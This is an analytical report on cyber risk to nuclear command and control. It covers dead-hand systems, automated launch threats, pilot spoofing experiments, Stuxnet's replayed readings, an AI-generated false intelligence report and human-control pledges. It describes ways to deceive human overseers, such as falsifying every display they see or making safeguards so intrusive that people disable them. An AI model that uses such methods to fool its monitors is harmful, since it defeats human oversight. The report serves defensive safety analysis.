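Yarynich saw activation as a safeguard. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leadership died. This argument has some merit, because the leader would otherwise have to decide within minutes. A Soviet general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when he had to push a button during a 1972 exercise and asked whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).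 But the same reassurance makes it easier to switch the system on. If an intruder had planted a false warning to prompt this, they would have one fewer condition to falsify.

Perimeter could also fail at the "always" half, by not enabling retaliation after a real attack. If an attacker destroyed the general staff but kept sending a false signal that its communication line still worked, launch authority would never pass to the bunker.

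### What the bunker crew adds

Stanislav Petrov, who judged a warning of American missiles false in 1983, could wait to see whether other evidence confirmed it, and none did. Perimeter's crew would be in a worse position, because they receive authority only when the line to headquarters is dead and they cannot reach the people best able to correct a mistake. If their displays use the same sensors as the automatic test, the crew are seeing the same evidence again, and they may trust the test's result too readily.

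Even so, the officers could do three things that a relay could not. They could refuse to launch, wait, or look for evidence from outside the system, as a British submarine captain does by listening for BBC Radio 4. The command rockets are only for retaliation, so waiting an hour might do little harm if they and enough missiles had survived. A civilian broadcast from an undamaged city would be hard to reconcile with a nuclear attack on that city. Whether the bunker can receive such broadcasts is not public, but a source of outside evidence would probably improve safety more than a fourth officer would.

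The United States responded to the same fear by spreading authority among more people. Blair wrote that senior US commanders had advance permission to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Delegation leaves the final judgement with an officer, but it also means an impostor could try to deceive more people.

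### A wargame about hacked nuclear forces

Perimeter's designers were worried about a missile attack. Hacking might give states a new reason to build similar systems, since an intruder could cut leaders off from their weapons without destroying anything. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people respond to that possibility, using a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included officials, military officers, academics and students, and 71% were American.

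Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region, sent in security forces and hinted at nuclear use. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons, some had a matching weakness in their own NC3, some had both and some had neither.

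| Condition | On nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Among players with a weakness and no cyber weapon, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. Many scholars had expected the opposite, that the weakness would tempt leaders to launch before they lost the ability to.

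The cyber weapon was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its NC3. Teams also had more faith in the weapon than their briefing justified. The handouts described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical, hedged language, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. Just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon still included one in their plans.

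If the teams were spread evenly, 21% is only about six teams, so the difference between 21% and 11% means little. The difference between teams with and without the weapon is more convincing, although it too is based on about nine teams that used nuclear weapons.

#### Handing over the decision

Worryingly, Schneider and colleagues report that many teams responded to the weakness by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or automating it. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to disconnect its NC3 and bring it "to an autonomous level". Some hoped this would also deter Other State by making its cyber weapon look useless.

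A team with both the cyber weapon and the NC3 vulnerability went furthest towards automatic retaliation. Even in the milder scenario, it told lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State attacked with nuclear weapons or succeeded in attacking its NC3. Under that order, a successful hack of its NC3 would trigger nuclear retaliation. The order seems more dangerous given that more than four in five teams with a cyber weapon used it once the crisis became severe, partly because they thought it less escalatory than an air strike. Two governments acting this way could start a nuclear war while each believed it was being careful.

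So fear of hacking can lead people to automate parts of the chain of command, at least in a game. The strength of this effect is less clear because the evidence comes from written plans and survey answers, whereas for nuclear alert the researchers compared rates between conditions. They also made the cyber threat deliberately extreme, and say that such an effective weapon is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised network with few backups. Nobody played Other State, so no team had to deal with an opponent's response to its plan.

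### Threats that a computer would carry out

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could guarantee retaliation but could not use the system to frighten anyone beforehand. A state might instead announce an automatic system to get its way. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other one has to. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out anyway unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account.

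Three experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, President Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected the NATO action. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

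| Sample | Belief that Russia would launch | Willingness to back down | Perceived risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher: 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Higher: support for defying Russia fell by 9 points | No significant difference |

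The second and third experiments were a harder test because they dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Oddly, automation made some of the politicians more willing to give in, even though it did not make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest either that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought an automatic threat would be easier to cite to voters as a reason for backing down.

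The effect on politicians is also smaller than nine points suggests. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports it as 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. That version also tested a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. Replacing the vaguer threat with an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control shifted the politicians' responses by 0.39 points, about twice as much as automating the threat did. A leader who wanted to frighten Parliament could therefore get most of the effect by making an explicit nuclear threat, without giving up control.

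### Dangers, doubts and bluffs

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automatic nuclear retaliation could tempt three kinds of state: one that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, one that fears a very fast conventional defeat, and one that is already losing. They do not recommend it to any state. The system could malfunction, like the software that contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A third party could hack it to start a war between its enemies, or an opponent could hack it to prevent retaliation. If it used machine learning, its owners might not understand how it reached a decision.

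Hacking deserves more weight than it gets in this scenario, because the system described would be much easier to set off than Perimeter. It would not require an explosion, a dead communications line or a crew. One false report of NATO aircraft would be enough, and early-warning systems have produced many false reports without any hacking. An override would reduce the danger, but it would also make retaliation less automatic by allowing people to stop it. Anyone who could block or forge the override would then have some control over the outcome.

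Public knowledge of an automatic launch system also gives opponents good reason to look for a way into it. In the wargame, most teams that had such access used it once the crisis became severe.

Other scholars doubt that threats of this kind work at all. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined past crises and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. Sceptics cite failures such as the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result. The British experiments do not refute these doubts. Even in the first, between 42% and 47% of participants supported defying Russia, and Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the shifts "meaningful but modest".

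Another objection is that nobody would believe a state's claim to have automated its retaliation. Leaders dislike giving up control, and a state would not reveal its source code to prove that it had done so. It would also have good reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this but reply that a reasonable chance that the system is real may be enough, especially if the state is desperate or known to distrust its generals. Their experiments cannot test that reply, because every participant read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

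Open support for automatic launch is rare. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", because new weapons leave leaders too little time to respond. Lowther had earlier proposed an uncrewed nuclear bomber. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing international consensus against letting machines replace human judgement in nuclear use. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, even a speaker who favoured AI in almost every part of NC3 made an exception for automatic weapons release. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

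Schwartz and Horowitz advise nuclear powers to strengthen their ability to retaliate, so that they have less reason to automate. For cyberattacks, Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more paths between the remaining ones, which would also make attackers less sure of success. Schneider (2026) later added that highly centralised command networks can encourage deliberate escalation, but that complexity and entanglement between networks make accidental or inadvertent nuclear use more likely. Extra paths are therefore safer than a dead hand only if the people who run the network can still understand all of it.

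## Whether people notice and stop a cyberattack

People who argue for keeping a crew in a bomber, submarine or bunker assume that the crew will realise something is wrong and act in time. The closest public experiments tested airline pilots, student pilots and drone operators, not nuclear crews. Most of the airline pilots noticed a problem, but they often misjudged the cause, and some switched off safety equipment that was working properly.

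### Airline pilots under attack

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, put 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 in a flight simulator and imitated radio attacks on three safety systems. Each pilot flew with only an experimenter, who helped with the controls but gave no advice on decisions. After a practice flight, each pilot made three flights of about half an hour, with a different attack during each. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not what would happen or when.

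In one attack, the system that warns of approaching ground issued a warning to pull up just before landing. In another, the collision avoidance system detected aircraft that did not exist and issued instructions to climb or descend. The third attack replaced the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway with one that led to the far end of the runway, where there might not be enough room to stop.

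| System attacked | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ground warning | 20 pilots abandoned the landing and 10 landed despite the alarm | 12 switched the system off |
| Collision avoidance | Pilots typically obeyed four or five false orders before changing the settings | 15 set it to warn without giving orders, and 11 switched it off |
| Landing beam | 26 abandoned the landing and 4 landed by eye | The 26 split between five other ways of landing |

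All the pilots kept their aircraft safe, which supports the idea of people as a backup. But they noticed the false landing beam late. On average they broke off the approach at 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown. By then they could see the runway and the lights beside it that show whether an aircraft is too high. Several said bad weather would have made the problem much harder to spot.

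The pilots switched off the attacked system in 23 of the 60 flights (38%) with attacks on the two warning systems. This figure excludes attacks on the landing beam. The warning equipment still worked and could have saved the aircraft if a real hill or another real aircraft had appeared later. An intruder who cannot disable a safeguard might therefore make it so unbearable that people switch it off.

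Smith and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because every flight after the practice one contained an attack. A pilot who suspected sabotage on every flight would have seemed good at detecting it. Many pilots also treated the attacks as ordinary faults. This may do little harm in an airliner, since the remedy for an attack and a fault is often the same, but it matters more on a nuclear platform, because an intruder who has corrupted one system may have corrupted others.

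Two earlier simulator studies that Smith and colleagues summarise had similar results. In one, an attack on ground-based navigation aids left pilots less able to monitor their instruments, though a warning helped. In the other, crews noticed most of the attacks on their navigation and flight management systems.

### A correct map that pilots overlooked

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), Durieux, Taylor and colleagues gave 30 student pilots a harder test, in which false satellite navigation data triggered no alarms. On one flight, the data steered the pilots towards the wrong airport, and on another, towards the wrong runway in poor visibility. On the third, their speed appeared to drop to zero soon after takeoff.

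The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners took about 52 seconds, and those with commercial licences or instructor ratings took 42. At first, all of them seemed to think that an instrument or radio had failed. The experienced students handled the attacks better and were more likely to radio for help when unsure. But they were just as likely as beginners to look for evidence that fitted their first guess. A single analyst made that last judgement, without a validated measure.

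The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so the map always showed the aircraft's correct position. The students gave about 71% of their attention to the group of displays that included the false readings. They hardly looked at the map on two of the three flights, though those two attacks mainly called for comparing the displays with the engine and backup instruments.

Durieux and colleagues do not give an overall detection rate. They note that they removed the alarms and air traffic controllers that would normally help, so real pilots might do better. But the correct map probably prevented some mistakes that a more thorough attacker could have caused.

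### Drone operators who check the view

A remote pilot can use the drone's camera, in place of a window, to check for false navigation signals. The pilot compares the camera's view with a map and judges whether the drone is where it reports itself to be. The camera does not rely on satellite signals, so its picture is separate evidence. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) tested this method in an experiment at Duke University, and the results supported it.

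The checks take attention away from the mission, so an operator cannot make them all the time. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a game between the operator and an attacker who feeds the drone false position data too subtle for its software to detect. The drone therefore has to request checks without any indication of when they are most needed. The researchers watched people doing the task on a simulated control station and used their strategies to work out when the drone should request a check. The interval matters because a drone flying at 300 km/h covers 50 kilometres between checks ten minutes apart.

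False alarms could be a larger problem. In an invented example, one flight in 1,000 is under attack, and an operator catches 90% of the attacks but also raises the alarm on 5% of normal flights. In 100,000 flights, the operator would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise 4,995 false alarms. Commanders would probably start to ignore the alarms, since fewer than 2% would be real. The operator therefore needs a quick second test, such as a comparison with the inertial navigation system, before anyone aborts a mission.

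The drone's camera would have exposed an attack like the one at White Sands. It is less useful against an intruder inside the drone's computers, because the picture passes through those computers before it reaches the operator. A crew aboard can look at the ground directly.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The Patriot operators in 2003 showed automation bias by trusting a machine too much. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system that deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser *USS Vincennes* in 1988. The ship's combat system correctly identified an approaching aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people aboard. Telling crews to distrust their computers would therefore reduce automation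 bias but make algorithm aversion more likely.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on when people trust AI too much or too little, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If crews behave the same way, a short course on AI could make them trust it more without helping them spot its mistakes.

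In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. The cadets were less prone to both mistakes. Military education may be the reason, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The comparison group had also answered about two or more years earlier, when people had less experience with AI, which may explain part of the difference.

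Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that is more worrying for nuclear forces. People make more errors of this kind when the automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A nuclear crew may work for years with displays that are almost never wrong, then have to doubt them on the day an intruder has corrupted them. Drills with false readings could keep crews in the habit of checking.

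### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet hid the damage it did at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, from the operators who were supposed to notice it. It recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them on the operators' screens while it interfered with the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

The malware could not hide the centrifuges it broke. Outside analysts estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them around the end of 2009. But the machines were unreliable anyway, so their failure did not point clearly to sabotage. A security company in Belarus identified the malware in June 2010 after a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. Outsiders do not know what the staff at Natanz suspected before then, but no public evidence suggests that they understood the cause.

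The airline pilots could compare a false reading with runway lights, other navigation aids or the view outside. The operators at Natanz lacked this advantage because the display and the machinery depended on the same compromised controllers, so more attentive operators would have seen the same normal readings.

### Why a good crew may add less than it seems

If a crew stopped nine in ten dangerous intrusions, a figure invented for illustration, it would cut the danger tenfold.

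Now suppose that in 30% of cases the intruder also controls everything the crew sees, and the crew stops none of these attacks. In the other 70%, it still misses one in ten. The remaining share of the danger is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so the crew reduces the danger by a factor of only 2.7. The 30% of cases are common-cause failures, in which the same intrusion defeats both the equipment and the crew.

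| Arrangement | Danger that remains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The crew always has some true information | 0.10 | 10 times |
| The intruder controls everything the crew sees in 30% of cases | 0.37 | 2.7 times |
| The same 30%, with a second person who catches nine in ten of the intrusions the first one misses | 0.307 | 3.3 times |
| The original crew, with the intruder controlling everything in only 10% of cases | 0.19 | 5.3 times |

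Adding a second person barely helps, because both people see the same false displays. Even a perfect crew would leave 30% of the danger. Giving the original crew an instrument that the intruder usually cannot reach helps much more. By this reasoning, the B-21's two pilots are a better safeguard against hackers if the bomber gives them a separate source of information to check.

### What Petrov knew

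In 1983, when Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning false, he had information that his computer did not supply. Soviet warning satellites had reported one American missile and then four more. He later explained that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

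Petrov's knowledge of how an attack should look was an independent check, since no fault in the satellites could change it. The radars were another, but they could detect missiles only later in flight. Petrov admitted that he had never been sure he was right. A false report of several hundred missiles would have been harder to dismiss than one of five, and an intruder who understood his thinking would have had no reason to fake so few.

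Keating argues that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov is a poor guide to how often people succeed, because he became famous for doing something unusual. He had technical training and knew the system's weaknesses. He said that colleagues with a purely military education might have reported an attack.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

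In September 2026 CNN disclosed a case in which false information got past several people. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

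An analyst had used AI to produce the report. Brittiney V's newsletter article *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), which retells CNN's story, adds that the analyst used AI twice, once to reach the conclusion and again to format it as a standard intelligence report. If so, the formatting may have done as much harm as the conclusion, because officers treat that format as a sign that somebody has checked the contents.

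Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who led the wargame on hacked nuclear forces, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their sources. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while knowing less about where the data came from. The case also fits Shanahan's concern about AI in the intelligence systems around nuclear command. Nobody has suggested that hackers were involved, but an intruder who planted a similar falsehood could exploit the same trust.

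*US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that people stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin. How they found the error is not public, so it is hard to tell whether a routine check caught it or somebody happened to look more closely. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and another from the same war, according to *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026).

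In the other case, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that the probable cause was outdated data in the military's AI-supported targeting system. The school was one of 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds, although staff may have prepared some of the targets beforehand. Kahn and colleagues report that American units using this system had earlier matched, with twenty people, a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. A team that small has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

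### Refusing a genuine order

A crew that is quick to suspect an intruder will sometimes refuse a genuine order, which violates the requirement that genuine orders always be carried out. How suspicious the crew should be depends on the harm of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an order is false, *L* the harm of obeying a false order and *R* the harm of refusing a genuine one. Refusing is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*. If obeying a false order would be 99 times as harmful as refusing a genuine one, the crew should refuse whenever it thinks the chance of a false order is above 1%.

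Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why delay is valuable. When waiting to confirm an order does little harm, as is usually the case on a submarine, even a slight doubt justifies waiting.

Refusals can have a common cause too. Suppose each of four crews has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a genuine order. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four refuse is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. But if an intruder had a 1% chance of making every crew doubt its orders, that would be 1,600 times as likely as four independent mistakes. A rival could therefore disarm a country by making its crews too suspicious to launch.

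### How far nuclear crews resemble the test subjects

Nuclear crews differ from the people in these experiments in ways that pull in both directions.

| | People in the experiments | Nuclear crews | Probable effect on nuclear crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of an attack | The airline pilots knew that the study was about cyberattacks | They may never meet one in a whole career | Slower to suspect one |
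| Colleagues | Each pilot flew alone | Usually at least two people | Better, unless they all rely on the same display |
| Practice | Little or none with these attacks | Frequent drills in authenticating orders | Better at catching forged orders, but perhaps not false sensor data |
| Outside evidence | The airline pilots had runway lights and other landing aids | Submarines and bunkers may have very little | Harder to confirm a suspicion |
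| Stakes | No real danger | Possibly nuclear war | More care, or more confusion |

The 30 airline pilots are probably the closest match for a bomber crew, because they were professionals with a cockpit full of instruments. But their half-hour flights did not test the effects of exhaustion on a 40-hour mission. One pilot said that his response to the ground warning would depend partly on how tired he was.

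The experiments are least informative about launch orders, because in all of them people had to detect false information about a vehicle or a target. Nuclear crews have codes for detecting a forged order, which should be more dependable than a feeling that something looks odd. But a genuine order based on false warning data is more like the Chinese ship report, since it arrives in the right format from the right office.

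### Making a crew an independent check

To stop an intrusion, a crew needs accurate information, the training to interpret it, enough time, a physical way to intervene and permission to use it. If each of these were present 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be present only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To stop 90% of intrusions, the crew would need each one to be present about 98% of the time.

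*Separate instruments* should not share software, sensors or wiring with the system they check. Examples would include a paper chart, a simple compass or a civilian radio receiver. A second screen fed by the same computer would not qualify, even if it looked different.

*Physical switches* let the crew act on what they find, as in the argument for putting a person aboard the B-21. But the airline pilots' willingness to turn off equipment that was working properly is a reason to choose carefully what a switch can disconnect. A switch that prevents a weapon's release does little harm if used by mistake in peacetime, but one that disables a warning system could deprive the crew of accurate information.

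Training has to cover deception as well as breakdowns. In the student study, experience made pilots faster but did not stop them looking for evidence that fitted their first guess. Nearly all the airline pilots thought simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable, although some warned that careless training could teach people to distrust good systems. Drills should therefore include genuine alarms and orders, and instructors should count wrongful refusals as failures too.

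The time a crew has to respond to a cyberattack depends partly on the design of the force. The students took most of a minute to respond, and often still misunderstood the problem. A bomber crew that can circle for an hour has time to correct such a mistake, but a missile crew under attack might not.

*Permission to stop* may be the hardest to arrange, because commanders want obedience. Airline rules require pilots to follow the collision system's orders at once, and the pilots in the simulator flew several needless climbs and descents before most of them lowered the setting. Petrov's Soviet superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly during the alarm. Arkhipov's seniority helped him restrain the captain of B-59. A junior officer with the same doubts would need a rule that lets anyone on the crew call a halt while others check, with no punishment for an honest mistake.

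## Pledges of human control and reviews of nuclear fail-safes

Governments could require separate instruments, time to think and permission to stop in the rules for their nuclear forces. In public, they have made the much more general promise that people, not AI, will stay in control. Another approach is the fail-safe review, in which independent experts search a nuclear force for weaknesses that could lead to an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised explosion. A promise of human control mainly guards against a government handing decisions to a machine, while reviewers can also look for ways to deceive the people who decide.

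### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" suggests that the promise covers early warning as well as the launch. But Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers it unclear whether "the loop" in such promises includes assessing warning data or recommending targets.

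In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the way the weapons function, the checks on messages from command authorities, and the need for people to act before a presidential decision takes effect. The other commitments do not cover the checks on messages, which an impostor would have to defeat. The act does not mention early warning.

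Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI. A prime minister who approved a launch on a computer's advice would arguably satisfy that wording, even if machines did everything else. The following month, in a paper for that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise to keep people involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

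The November 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is the narrowest, because it affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not mention warning or execution. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, have now affirmed the principle in some form.

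| Text | Warning | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| US defence act for 2025 | Not mentioned | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Probably | Yes | Yes |

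None of these texts requires a person aboard the platform. Even the broad American wording would allow an uncrewed nuclear B-21, as long as people on the ground controlled the release of its weapons.

None of these pledges would stop an intruder who deceives the people in control, either. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader would be in the loop but would have no other information to judge the recommendation by. An intruder who falsified the data could therefore cause a launch without the government breaking its pledge.

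Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they focus attention on what people actually do, although nobody has defined them firmly. A promise that leaders will always have an independent source of warning would be more useful against hackers.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" of NC3. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and invited them to tell other countries how they put those policies into practice, as far as their security allowed. The resolution is not legally binding.

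Mexico proposed the General Assembly resolution, according to *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025). It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

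Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the objections. Russia considered the debate premature because the nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed the subject among themselves. France, Britain and the United States complained that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the text left out nuclear risks from AI beyond NC3 and overlooked how much states differ in how they run their systems and what they disclose.

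The three Western governments were right about the omission, since the only benefits of AI the resolution mentions concern disarmament. But the resolution does not prohibit AI in NC3, and its main demand is close to what they had promised in 2022. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. The nuclear powers may also have disliked being invited to explain their safeguards to other countries.

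The United States objected more broadly to a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying it risked creating a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That resolution also passed and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first on the subject under UN auspices (Klare (2026), *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

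On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which is separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, repeated the call for human control and explicitly included early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The Assembly did consider hacking. The preamble to its resolution lists "exploitation or intrusion" among the weaknesses of AI that could lead to unauthorised nuclear use, but the Assembly still called for human control as the remedy.

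### What a fail-safe review examines

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of nuclear weapons and the systems around them, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The American commission of 1992 carried out such a review, and its advice led the US Navy to lock up its submarine captains' launch keys. A general pledge of human control would not have required that change, because the submarines already had people in the loop.

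Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 to order a new review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. The Pentagon has published little about how the reviewers worked, so outsiders cannot judge whether they tried to break into the systems or mainly studied documents, which would have been a much weaker test.

The yearly assessment of NC3's cyber resilience is a separate requirement, dating from December 2017. According to *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), the heads of US Strategic Command and US Cyber Command carry it out together. The assessment is not independent, because the head of Strategic Command also leads the NC3 enterprise.

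Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote their report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative with advice from a group of former officials, military leaders and experts. They started from a bleak finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, in 2013. The board had concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. The group therefore assumed that nuclear systems with digital parts might already be compromised, and it examined four scenarios. A promise of human control would help little with any of them, whereas a review could look for the weakness in advance:

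| Scenario | Effect of a promise of human control | What a review could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Warning systems report a false attack during a crisis | The president decides, but on false information | Whether another source could expose the error in time |
| A cyberattack cuts links between leaders, crews or rival governments | None | Whether the backup links share a weakness |
| An employee of a supplier plants malware in a weapon component | None | Where parts come from and how engineers test them |
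| Intruders disable a base's security systems and steal a weapon | None | Guards, locks and computers as one system |

The last scenario draws on events at Incirlik, a Turkish air base where the United States kept nuclear weapons. During the attempted coup of 2016, the base lost power, American aircraft could not fly, and the Turkish authorities detained the base's Turkish commander. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommended that the United States and other nuclear-armed countries regularly review how hackers and thieves might work together.

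### Buying time to decide

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer did not expect better cybersecurity to be enough. They argued that giving leaders more time, perhaps by keeping fewer missiles ready for immediate launch, might be the only way to compensate for the risk of a falsified warning. They also recommended more diverse equipment, continued use of some non-digital systems, and a roster of experts who could be called quickly after an intrusion.

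The group disagreed about a proposal to let the president respond to a warning by ordering retaliation that would begin only after a fixed delay, such as ten hours, and perhaps only if sensors had confirmed a nuclear attack and its source. Supporters said the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, while an enemy would still expect retaliation. Critics feared that a delayed order would be easier to give and might be hard to reverse, and that a leak could provoke an attack. Some also objected that the proposal would take people out of the loop.

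The proposal has much in common with Perimeter. Whether it would satisfy the 2022 American promise depends on what happens when the delay ends. If officers had to confirm the order, a human would be in the loop for its execution. If a computer released it automatically, an intruder could start a war by blocking the cancellation of an order given only as a precaution.

### Reviews that include AI

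In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgement was central to decisions. The organisation warns that these assumptions may no longer hold. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, so it can influence a nuclear decision without being part of the command system.

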